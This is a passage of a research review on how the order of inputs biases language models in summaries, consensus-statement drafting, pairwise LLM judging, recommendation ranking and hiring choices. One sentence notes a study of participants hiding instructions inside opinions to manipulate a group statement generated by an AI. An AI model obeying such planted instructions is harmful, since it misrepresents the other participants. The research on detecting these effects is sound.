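The summary includes an average of 4.2 comments whether they are grouped by department or shuffled. When they are grouped, more than half of the included comments come from the engineers. Shuffling gives each comment a one in three chance of a top place, so its chance of being included is ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 30%, or about 47%, whichever department it came from.

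But whoever gets one of the top three places still has an 80% chance of being included, and a single shuffle gives each department exactly one of those places only 32% of the time. Shuffling works better with larger groups. If each department sends 30 comments and the top 30 places have the advantage, a shuffled list usually gives each department between 13 and 15 comments in the summary, while a grouped list gives 24 to the first department and 9 to each of the others.

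Averages over many topics can also hide unfairness within each one. The gaps Olabisi and Agrawal report match the differences between similarities already averaged over the 25 topics. If a shuffled list favoured one dialect on one topic and another dialect on the next, the two biases would partly cancel.

However, the example doesn't fully explain their results. They also counted the words that each summary shared with the tweet in each place on the list. When the tweets were grouped, summaries by PRIMERA, BART and LED shared up to three times as many words with the start of the list as with the rest. When the tweets were shuffled, there was no notable peak. If early places had a fixed advantage, the shuffled lists should have produced a peak too, because the words were counted by place, not by group.

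Olabisi and Agrawal infer that models favour early text only when it is linguistically similar. A run of similar tweets might set the vocabulary for the whole summary. Alternatively, the summary might draw on only a few early tweets but share words with the rest of their block because people in the same group write alike. Shuffling would scatter those similar tweets, making the peak in shared words smaller and easier to miss.

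### Three articles in every order

A later experiment found that a more recent model favoured the first text. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 120 news articles about abortion and arranged them in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders. Ma prompted it for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

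Every article therefore appeared in every place. Ma compared each summary with its three source articles and found that an article's BERTScore was higher when it came first:

| Article | First place minus second | First place minus third |
|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 |

All six differences were statistically significant, but second and third place did not differ reliably, so only the opening article had a clear advantage. An article's place explained about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and 4% for opposing ones. These effects are modest, and a BERTScore difference of 0.03 does not translate simply into sentences or arguments gained.

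ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect. Ma attributes this to the model adopting the first article's framing and vocabulary without copying its sentences, which semantic similarity can detect but the other two measures largely miss. For supportive articles, the ROUGE-L result was close to significant (p = 0.055), and the statistical test may not have been sensitive enough. It pooled the scores from all 40 sets instead of comparing each article's scores across positions, so ordinary differences between articles added noise.

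Whether earlier or later text has more influence may depend on the task. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model combined five other models' answers to questions with known right answers. It was more accurate when the stronger models' answers came later in the prompt than when they came earlier, which suggests that later answers had more influence. These texts were attempts at a correct answer, not opinions that deserved equal space in a summary.

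### A thousand comments and no trend

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested much longer lists and found that a comment's position had no clear effect on how well summaries represented it. The study collected 1,000 comments on US tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments on each topic and then all 1,000. DeliberationJudge scored how well the summaries represented each comment. Averaged over every 20 consecutive positions, the scores fluctuated but showed no consistent rise or fall down the list.

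The same scoring method could detect other kinds of unequal treatment. People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' had lower representation scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the team used software to find comments with unusual content, the average difference was 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups. The method would therefore probably have detected a lasting advantage of several hundredths for the first half of the list.

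The test could have missed a narrower effect. If only the opening comment gained, as in Ma's experiment, a gain of 0.03 on this scale would raise the average for the first 20 places by only 0.0015. The test also checked for a steady trend, so it provides little evidence about an advantage shared by both ends of the list.

The comments also seem to have kept their places, since the team described the shorter input as the first 500 comments of the longer one. The study was therefore not a swap test, and the score for a place depends partly on whether the people there happened to hold common opinions. Averaging over 20 comments reduces this problem, but moving the same comment around the list would remove it.

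Even a flat line would not prove that the model used every comment. As in the counting tests, the start of a shuffled list is a decent sample of the whole. If 30% of people oppose tariffs because of higher prices, a model that reads only the first 100 of 1,000 comments will probably still include that argument. Someone in place 900 who made the same argument would count as well represented even though deleting their comment would not change the summary, because the score only measures whether a person's opinion appears there.

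Only people with rare opinions would suffer noticeably. If just five of the 1,000 people raise a particular concern, there is a 59% chance that none of them is among the first 100, in which case the concern would go unread. Across the 18 models in the team's main comparison, summary quality rose as the number of comments increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. This could be because later comments mostly repeated earlier ones, because the models neglected them, or both. A better test would measure the effect of position on unusual comments alone, which the team had already identified.

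### Why the findings differ

Article order also had no significant effect in a study of political news summaries. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) asked 13 open models to summarise sets of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They compared a random order with orders that put an article of each leaning first in turn. None of 195 comparisons on five measures of fairness was statistically significant, and the average effect was tiny.

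| Experiment | Texts in each prompt | Order | Models | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets | grouped by dialect or shuffled | seven, from BART to Claude 3 Opus | first group favoured, strongly by three older models |
| Ma | 3 articles | all six orders | Gemini 2.5 Flash | first article slightly favoured |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | 500 or 1,000 comments | scores compared by place in a list | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-30B | no consistent trend |
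| Huang and colleagues | at least 3 articles | each leaning first, or random | 13 open models | no significant difference |

The use of newer models is at most part of the explanation. Claude 3 Opus was far steadier than BART, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, released a year after Claude 3 Opus, still favoured the first article. Models from 2026 also made large order-dependent errors when finding the majority label among 2,000 texts.

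List length doesn't explain the pattern either, at least not in the expected direction. The order effect generally grew with the list in those counting tests, but among the summaries it appeared with three articles and not with 1,000 comments. One position does matter more in a short list, since the first article is a third of Ma's list and the first comment is a thousandth of the longest one.

Grouping fits the evidence better. An article presents one point of view for hundreds of consecutive words, so Ma's prompts resemble Olabisi and Agrawal's grouped tweets more than their shuffled ones. In a long list of unsorted comments, supporters and opponents are mixed together, and many people repeat each other. The tariff comments are already labeled by whether their writers expected a positive or negative impact, so researchers could group them by side, test each side in first position, and see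 whether the null result holds.

Huang and colleagues also used whole articles, so grouping can't explain their result, but their choice of measures might. One measure, Equal Fairness, sorts a summary's sentences into left, centre and right, then subtracts the smallest share from the largest. Suppose a model gives half its sentences to whichever of three articles comes first and a quarter to each of the others. The gap is then 25 percentage points whether the left-leaning article comes first, the right-leaning one does, or the order is random. The measure would show no difference between these orders, even though the first article always gets twice as many sentences as either of the others.

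Ratio Fairness, the distance between the political mix of the articles and that of the summary, has a similar limitation. The remaining three measures cover neutral tone, the share of named people and organisations that the summary keeps, and the sentiment towards them. None directly shows whether the summary moves towards the article placed first. Huang and colleagues could test this by comparing the left-wing share of the same summaries when a left-leaning article comes first and when a right-leaning one does.

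Their reported p-values are also puzzling because they run only from 0.497 to 0.695. If order had no effect, 195 uncorrected tests should produce values spread between 0 and 1, with about ten below 0.05. The published range may describe averages or corrected values. Either way, the result is weak evidence against the kind of effect Ma found.

### Systems that draft a statement for the group

Some systems go beyond summarising and write a statement that the members of a group are meant to endorse. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described by Tessler and colleagues. One model reads everyone's opinions and drafts many candidate statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

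The order of people can affect the drafting, where one prompt contains all the opinions. It has no obvious way to affect the predictions, which are made for one person at a time, or the voting rule, except perhaps through a tie-break. The simulated election includes everyone, but it can only choose among the existing drafts, so if they all neglect the person at the end of the list, the winning draft will too. Tessler and colleagues note that the original system had no special mechanism to make the drafts represent the group's range of views; it only prevented exact duplicates.

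*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that put the opinions in a new random order for each draft, both to make the output depend less on order and to produce more varied drafts. The developers also reshuffled the opinions on each pass through the training examples, so the model rarely trained on the same ordering twice.

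The system usually wrote 16 drafts and kept the one with the best predicted approval. With five people, there is an 86% chance that each person's opinion comes first in at least one draft. If the opening opinion tends to shape a draft, most groups will have a draft shaped by each member, and the selection step can compare them. Reshuffling for each draft is better than shuffling once, which would give the same person the advantage in every draft.

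Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports a similar safeguard in the Habermas Machine's data. The machine's creators made about 20 random orderings of the opinions in each prompt, partly to reduce order effects. Gudiño-Rosero used 301 of the questions, with 6,020 versions in total, to study how a participant could manipulate a statement by hiding instructions in an opinion.

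The reordered prompts would make a good swap test to measure the effect of order, which randomising alone doesn't do. A researcher could generate several drafts from each version, estimate how much each person would agree with them, and compare a person's scores when that person is listed first, in the middle and last. Repeated drafts from a single order would serve as the baseline.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) avoids listing participants together in part of its method. One prompt asks a model to continue a statement given a single participant's opinion, so there is no order of participants in that prompt. To evaluate finished statements, an LLM judge still ranks them from numbered lists on a participant's behalf, and the order of the statements could affect that ranking.

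For very large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. The system could divide a thousand residents into 100 groups of ten and find common ground within each group, then among the groups in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Each prompt would contain a short list, so opinions in the middle or at the end should be less likely to get lost.

But the seating could then affect the outcome. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and four want Thai food while five want Italian. If two Thai supporters sit at each of two tables, Thai wins those tables 2 to 1 and loses the third 3 to 0, so it wins most tables even though most people want Italian. The effect might be weaker with the Habermas Machine, which is designed to find common ground rather than simply follow the majority at each table. An organiser would still need to randomise both the seating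 and the order of opinions at each table, and check whether a different seating plan changes the final statement.

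## Swap tests on pairs of options: what research on LLM judges shows

A group that asks a model to choose between two plans has to list one of them first. Most of the evidence on how this order affects the choice comes from swap tests on LLM judges. In a swap test, a model picks the better of two chatbot answers, then picks again with the order reversed.

### Four patterns of verdict

Call the answers X and Y. If the judge has to name a winner, each pair produces one of four patterns.

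| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | the judge prefers X |
| Y | Y | the judge prefers Y |
| X | Y | the first-listed answer won both times |
| Y | X | the second-listed answer won both times |

Some prompts also allow ties. Shi and colleagues treat two ties as a consistent verdict. If the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other, they count a flip towards the winning option's position.

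Suppose a judge compares *n* pairs. Let *p* be the number of flips towards the first place and *r* the number towards the second. Consistency is the share of pairs without a flip:

consistency = 1 − (*p* + *r*)/*n*.

For direction, Shi and colleagues use the preference fairness score, which weights the flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips. They present this as an improvement on dividing the two counts by the number of pairs, but the weights cancel out, because *r*²/(*r* + *p*) − *p*²/(*r* + *p*) equals *r* − *p*. The score is therefore just the share of pairs that flip towards the second place minus the share that flip towards the first:

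preference fairness = (*r* − *p*)/*n*.

With the simpler form, a reader can calculate the rate of each kind of flip from the two published scores. For example, a judge with a consistency of 0.76 and a preference fairness of −0.12 flips on 18% of pairs towards the first place and 6% towards the second, or 24% in total. If it always picks a winner, the first-listed answer wins 56% of the time.

### Early judges mostly favoured the first answer

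*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a deliberately hard test from 2023. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions, so the answers in a pair were usually very similar. Three judges compared each pair in both orders. A second version of the prompt renamed the two assistants, to check whether the judges favoured an answer's position or an assistant's name.

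| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1, assistants renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5, assistants renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4, assistants renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

With the original names, all three judges favoured the first answer. Claude-v1's preference depended heavily on the name "Assistant A", and it favoured the second answer when the names changed. GPT-4's results hardly changed, so its preference was for the first position rather than the name. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the examples introduced new biases.

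### Fifteen judges on twenty-two tasks

Shi and colleagues tested fifteen judges on a wider range of pairs. MT-Bench has 80 questions covering eight kinds of task, such as writing, maths and coding. The judges compared answers from 30 chatbots with those of an older chatbot, Vicuna-13B, and had to name a winner. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, making 4,800 judgments per judge. DevBench covered fourteen software-development tasks. Its fixed opponent was always human work, and the judges could declare a tie.

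They also ran some prompts three times without changing the order, and measured how often the answers matched each prompt's most common answer. With three runs and two possible answers, doubling the share of answers that don't match gives the expected rate of disagreement between two runs. The table uses this rate as a repeat baseline for eight of the judges on MT-Bench. All the table's percentages are calculated from rounded published scores.

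| Judge | Flip rate | Repeat baseline | Flips to the first | Flips to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 8% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | under 1% | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 6% | 7.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | 14% | 4.5% | 36.5% |

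Every flip rate is at least twice its baseline, so chance explains only part of the flipping. The baseline comes from a small sample of the questions, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter. Judges also no longer generally preferred the first answer. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all strongly preferred the second.

A judge's position bias on one benchmark did not reliably predict its bias on the other. GPT-4 was nearly balanced on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.02, but favoured the answer shown first on DevBench, at −0.13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also nearly balanced on MT-Bench, at 0.01, but favoured the answer shown second on DevBench, at 0.22. Claude 3 Haiku gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23% of the DevBench pairs, and nearly all its flips favoured the answer shown second. DevBench differed from MT-Bench in its tasks, its opponent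 and its tie option, so these comparisons don't show which difference was responsible.

In a regression analysis, the judge, the chatbots being compared and the task all helped to predict consistency, while the length of the answers added almost nothing.

### Close contests

Shi and colleagues' best-known finding is that position matters more when the two competitors are close in quality. They measured each chatbot's quality by its win rate against the fixed opponent, counting a win in both orders as 1 and a tie or a flip as ½. The quality gap is the distance between this win rate and ½. Judges were most consistent when the gap was large and least consistent when it was small. Large gaps also went with weaker leans toward one position, though less reliably.

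Part of this result follows from the definition of the gap. If a chatbot has *W* consistent wins and *L* consistent losses in *n* pairs, the gap is |*W* − *L*|/2*n*. This is at most half the consistency, so a gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 80%. The drop in consistency at small gaps is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A judge that consistently chose each chatbot for half the questions would have a gap of zero and perfect consistency.

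*Reliability without Validity* avoids this problem. It ran swap tests on sixteen judges, using both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs labelled for objective correctness. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%.

Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the opposite pattern, with flip rates about 40% lower on JudgeBench. Their verdicts also agreed best with the correct labels there, while those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini were among the least accurate. This suggests that flip rates depend on how much of the quality gap the judge can detect. A right and a wrong proof differ greatly in quality, but a judge that can't follow either of them can barely tell which is better.

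A simple formula shows why the same bias does more damage in a close contest. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe each judge by a single order effect *b*. If *d* is how much better the judge finds X than Y, then

log-odds that X wins = *d* + *b* when X comes first, and *d* − *b* when Y comes first.

If a judge with *b* = 1 rates the answers as equally good (*d* = 0), X wins 73% of the time when listed first and 27% when listed second. If it rates X as much better (*d* = 3), X wins 98% of the time when listed first and 88% when listed second. The same bias therefore lowers X's win rate by 46 percentage points when the answers are equal and by 10 when X is much better. If the judge always picks the answer with positive log-odds, order changes the verdict only when *d* lies between −1 and 1.

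### How far judges differed in 2026

Cai and colleagues had 21 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders, on three sets of questions, and collected more than 410,000 judgments. They fitted this formula to the roughly 381,000 that named a winner. The order effects varied considerably in size, and some judges leaned towards the first answer while others leaned towards the second. Judges with larger estimated effects tended to flip more often, as the formula predicts.

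*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula that also allows ties. The log-odds of X against Y are 2*θ* + 2*β* when X comes first and 2*θ* − 2*β* when it comes second, where *θ* is the judge's preference and *β* is its position bias. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4*β*. A tester who uses only one order sees only the sum of *θ* and *β* and can't separate them, however many judgments they collect.

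They applied it to three judges, run at temperature zero, that compared summaries of the same text. A negative *β* means the judge leans towards the second summary. The third column shows what the estimate implies for two equally good summaries, ignoring ties.

| Judge | Estimated *β* | Chance that the first summary wins | Chose the first both times | Chose the second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
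| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.57 | 24% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, since the plausible range for its *β* includes zero. The raw counts cast some doubt on this, because a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would happen by chance only about once in 200 tries if the pairs were independent. Still, the bias is clearly small compared with that of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts on these summaries depended almost entirely on position or label.

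*Reliability without Validity* reports a quite different result for Claude Haiku 4.5. When it judged chatbot answers in MT-Bench, the first answer's share of wins was only 0.041 away from one half. This gap varied widely among other judges in the study, including recent and expensive ones.

| Judge | Distance of the first answer's share from one half |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 |
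| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |

GPT-5.4 had a larger bias than the smaller model in its family, so capability alone doesn't predict how biased a model is. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which might do better with it on.

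The small differences in this table also need some caution because the index isn't a pure measure of position bias. Llama 3.3 70B had an index of 0.057, which would require a flip rate of at least 11.4% if every verdict named a winner, but its reported flip rate was 7.7%. Ties probably account for the discrepancy, or else the two measurements used different judgments.

Repeating a prompt in the same order doesn't show whether order affects a judge's choices, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same result every time. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest index, also had the highest agreement across repeated runs, at 0.992.

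### Identical options

When two options are identical, any preference between them must come from the position or the label. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested for this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each portfolio described by its expected return and a measure of risk, and required a one-letter answer, A or B. In 170 of the pairs, A and B were the same portfolio.

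An unbiased model would give each letter a probability of one half. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, with an average of 58% for the favoured letter, but the average was above 95% for nine of the twelve models. Six of the seven open models favoured the first option, and Gemma 4 31B favoured the second. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen words or word fragments as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to position.

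In the 2023 tests, by contrast, LLM judges could declare a tie, and they always did when the answers were identical. Buchanan and Foster's newer models had no tie option, so they may have recognised that the portfolios were the same but still had to pick one. The test shows how they break ties, which is usually by picking the same position each time.

Whether the lean matters depends on how far it extends beyond exact ties. Buchanan and Foster argue that it has no economic consequence, because models show it only when the portfolios are identical, so the investor gets the same thing either way. But elsewhere in the paper they say it arises between nearly identical options, and their statistical model treats it as a fixed bonus for one position in every menu.

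Their estimates show how much a position adds to the log-odds (from the identical menus) and how much an extra percentage point of expected return adds (from the other menus). Dividing the first by the second gives a rough value for such a bonus in percentage points of expected return.

| Model | Average probability of the favoured letter | Bonus in log-odds | Equivalent expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
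| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.41 | about 2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.33 | about 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 1.86 | about 11 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 4.95 | about 16 points |

Although the two models at the top look equally fair in the identical-options test, Llama 3.1 8B responds so weakly to returns that its small bonus is worth about five times as many points of return as the other model's. The returns on offer ran only from 2% to 18%, so a fixed bonus of 8 points or more would decide many choices between portfolios with different returns. If the models favor a position only when the portfolios are identical, the bonus must shrink quickly once the returns differ. A swap test on pairs that differ by one, two or three points would show whether it does.

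When Buchanan and Foster estimate risk preference, they show each menu in both orders and take half the difference between the two log-odds, which cancels any fixed bonus an option gets from its position.

### Why size and direction vary

The size of an order effect depends on the judge's bias and the gap it sees between the options, which the formula separates. A judge with the same bias throughout can therefore look nearly neutral on easy pairs and badly biased on hard ones. This may explain some of the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's two results, if it found the summaries harder to tell apart than the chatbot answers.

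It can't explain a change of direction. On DevBench, GPT-4 favoured the first position and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second, which must come from an interaction between the model and the task or prompt. The label is one possible cause, since Zhang and colleagues' prompt always called the second summary B, and the 2023 renaming test showed that a preference for a label can be strong.

Order bias also depends on whether the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares judges that do this with judges that give a verdict directly. For pairs, the mean squared difference between the verdicts in the two orders was always lower without written reasoning, even in cases where the mean absolute difference was higher. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so direct verdicts produced fewer extreme reversals.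 Perhaps writing an argument turns a weak preference into a firm verdict, and the order of the answers influences which argument the judge starts to write. When judges evaluated a whole list at once, though, an intermediate step before the final verdict reduced the bias.

A published bias score describes a particular combination of model, task and prompt, so it may not apply when someone uses a model to choose between options in a different task. If the model favours the second option in that task, correcting for a bias towards the first would make the bias worse.

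### Two plans for a divided group

Ten colleagues ask a model whether a trip to a lake or a trip to a city would suit the group better. Suppose the model follows Cai and colleagues' formula, with an order effect of 1 in favour of the first plan, and each vote in the margin between the plans adds 0.5 to *d*. The table shows how often the lake trip wins.

| Votes for lake and city | Lake listed first | Lake listed second | Average of both orders |
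|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 6 to 4 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 7 to 3 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 8 to 2 | 98% | 88% | 93% |

At 5 to 5, the order of the plans only breaks a tie, though it hands an advantage to whoever wrote the list.

A 6 to 4 split leaves no tie to break, so the order effect is an avoidable violation of neutrality. When the city trip comes first, the majority wins only half the time. If the plans were shuffled, the majority would still lose almost a third of the time.

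A plan's features can also decide a tied vote, as a nut allergy could in the choice of restaurant. If one colleague uses a wheelchair and the lake path has steps, there is a good reason not to pick the lake trip, even when the vote is 5 to 5. A model that picks it because it is listed first has let order override that reason. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand what should count, and preferably state it in the prompt.

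A close decision is also different for a group. When two chatbot answers are close, they are usually about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the judge picks. When a group is split 5 to 5, every member may still have a strong preference. Five people might badly want the lake and five might dread it. Buchanan and Foster's reassurance that a lean does little harm near indifference holds for a single investor, who would welcome either portfolio about equally. In a group, opposed preferences balance when they are added up, but whichever side loses suffers real harm. Position bias has the most influence on these contested decisions.

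How much influence it has there is uncertain, because most judges in this research assess the quality of answers rather than combine several people's stated preferences. A vote of 6 to 4 is narrow but unambiguous, so a model that counts the votes correctly would treat the difference as decisive, where the formula above assumes it is slight. Du's models, for example, made no errors when told which rule to apply to two people's ratings. The order effect could be much smaller than the table suggests when the prompt specifies majority rule, and closer to the table's figures when the prompt asks which plan would be "best for everyone". None of these experiments tested this by varying the margin of a vote.

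The 2023 researchers judged each pair in both orders and recorded any disagreement as a tie. This removes the bias but produces more ties. In the 6 to 4 case, the lake trip would win 44% of the time, the city trip would win 6%, and the other 50% would be ties.

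## Longer lists and simulated elections: which options gain from their place

With two options, position bias can only favour the first or the second. On a longer list, a model might favour the top, the bottom or somewhere in between, and an option might gain from following a weak one. The baseline for measuring bias also depends on the length of the list. If every option occupies every place equally often, a model without position bias picks the first of *m* options 1/*m* of the time, however good the options are.

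### Ranking films and books

Recommendation systems routinely use long lists. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B which films or books a person had liked and asked it to rank 10, 20 or 30 others for that person. They shuffled each list, had the model rank it, then reversed the list and had the model rank it again.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which subtracts the number of item pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and exact opposites −1. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2.

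| Items in the list | Films: τ | Films: pairs that changed order | Books: τ | Books: pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 16.5% | 0.55 | 22.5% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 0.48 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.47 | 26.5% | 0.47 | 26.5% |

In one version of the experiment, Bito and colleagues used lists of ten films that alternated between popular and obscure titles. They left these lists unshuffled to preserve the pattern, so repeated runs used the same prompt and show how much the results vary by chance. These runs had an average τ of 0.90, which means 5% of pairs changed order. Reversing the lists gave a τ of 0.63, with 18.5% of pairs changing order, so most of the change came from the list order rather than chance.

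The results don't show which end of the list gained. Bito and colleagues also correlated the order of the films in the prompt with their order in the model's ranking, and reported averages of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.16 for the three list lengths. The spread around these averages is so small that the figures are probably absolute values, which ignore direction. If so, they aren't evidence that early films tended to stay near the top, and a model that ranked the films at random would score about 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10.

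Kendall's tau also gives a swap between the 28th and 29th films the same weight as one between the first and second. It doesn't measure how often reversing the list changes the top film, which is what three friends choosing one film to watch need to know.

The remedy that Bito and colleagues propose has the same limitation. The model names one title, a program removes it from the list, and the model chooses again from the rest. With 30 films, this raised τ between the rankings from the original and reversed lists from 0.47 to 0.69. The share of a person's three favourites that reached the top five rose from 43% to 50% for films but fell from 53% to 44% for books. The first step is still a choice from the full list, so the method offers little to a group that needs only one winner.

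An older remedy, from recommender research by Hou and colleagues, is to shuffle the list several times and combine the rankings. In the 30-film test, combining three rankings at a time raised the average τ between final rankings from 0.51 to 0.68.

### Strong candidates gain at the top, weak ones further down

The direction of the order effect is clearer in hiring. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models to pick the strongest of three job candidates. The three résumés in each set came from the same quality tier, and the models saw them in all six orders. The table shows how often each model chose the candidate listed first, second and third.

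| Quality of all three résumés | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 / 9 / 1% | 52 / 20 / 28% | 61 / 16 / 23% |
| Good | 8 / 86 / 6% | 29 / 47 / 24% | 48 / 15 / 37% |
| Mediocre | 2 / 92 / 6% | 6 / 36 / 58% | 9 / 38 / 52% |
| Weak | 3 / 82 / 15% | 2 / 24 / 74% | 3 / 35 / 62% |

All three models favoured the first place when the candidates were excellent and a later place when they were weak, whereas every entry would be close to 33% without position bias. The point at which the preference shifted varied by model.

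The splits in the top two tiers are not significant for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, according to the published p-values. But the test statistics printed beside those p-values would normally be significant, so the p-values may be averages of separate tests for the four professions in the experiment. The results for the two lower tiers are significant for every model.

A tester who only reversed the list would miss GPT-4o mini's preference for the middle and find the model largely consistent in the lower three tiers.

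The pattern also appears outside hiring. When Yin and colleagues asked models which colour would suit a child's bedroom, the first place again gained most when the options were the best colours, while later places gained when they were the worst. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, was given pairs of colours and chose the first 91% of the time in the most suitable pair, but only 16%, 4% and 2% of the time in the other three. In a test with four colours, all three original models showed strong position preferences, though the test covered only one set of colours per model.

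These figures overstate how much order matters in a typical choice. Yin and colleagues kept only sets of three in which each option won in at least one order, and pairs in which neither option won consistently. Screening for close contests was reasonable, but it removed the cases where a model would have chosen the same option wherever it appeared. The screening probably did not cause the shift from the first place to later ones, because it applied to every tier.

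### When order overrides a preference

A model that picks whichever option comes first might have no preference between the options, so that the order only breaks a tie, or it might have a mild preference that the order overrides. At temperature zero, the model's choices are the same in both cases.

Yin and colleagues separated a model's preferences from the effect of order by adding randomness. Suppose a model gives option *a* a value of 5 and option *b* a value of 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, the first-listed option always wins, so each option wins half the time across both orders. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first option's value, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Across both orders, *b* now wins more often, which reveals the model's preference for it.

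They ran 600 comparisons for each pair of options at temperature one. The models had a statistically significant preference in eight of twelve colour pairs and five of twelve résumé pairs. Most of these preferences were slight, but Llama 3 8B chose one mediocre résumé over another 66% of the time. Order can therefore override a model's real preference as well as break a tie, although that preference doesn't prove that one résumé was better.

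The same experiments also found a bias toward certain names, which reordering the résumés would not reveal. The résumés used 30 common American names. If names made no difference, each would have been chosen in about 32 of the 960 three-way choices. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. Chance pairings of names with better or worse résumés could explain part of this gap. But in direct comparisons where each name appeared with both résumés and in both positions, Christopher Taylor was still chosen over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials.

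### Who benefits and who loses

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tests more models, twenty in all, but only on choices between two people. In twelve scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and in twelve others they lost something, such as a job or a home.

In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the first-listed person in 57.2% of roughly 24,000 decisions between a man and a woman. Most but not all models favoured the first-listed person. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of these decisions, so a candidate gained about as much from being listed first as from being female. In the unfavourable scenarios, the effect of order was much weaker or absent.

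A share of 57% is much lower than the 90% in the résumé table. It is an average over twenty models, which hides the most biased ones, and Rozado did not select for closely matched pairs. The 57% is therefore probably a better guide to ordinary decisions between two people.

Yin and colleagues changed the quality of the candidates, while Rozado changed what happened to the person chosen. Both found that the order effect depended on what the model was choosing, so the bias measured when a model picks a project to fund may not predict the bias when a committee picks one to cut.

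### A simulated vote in Zurich

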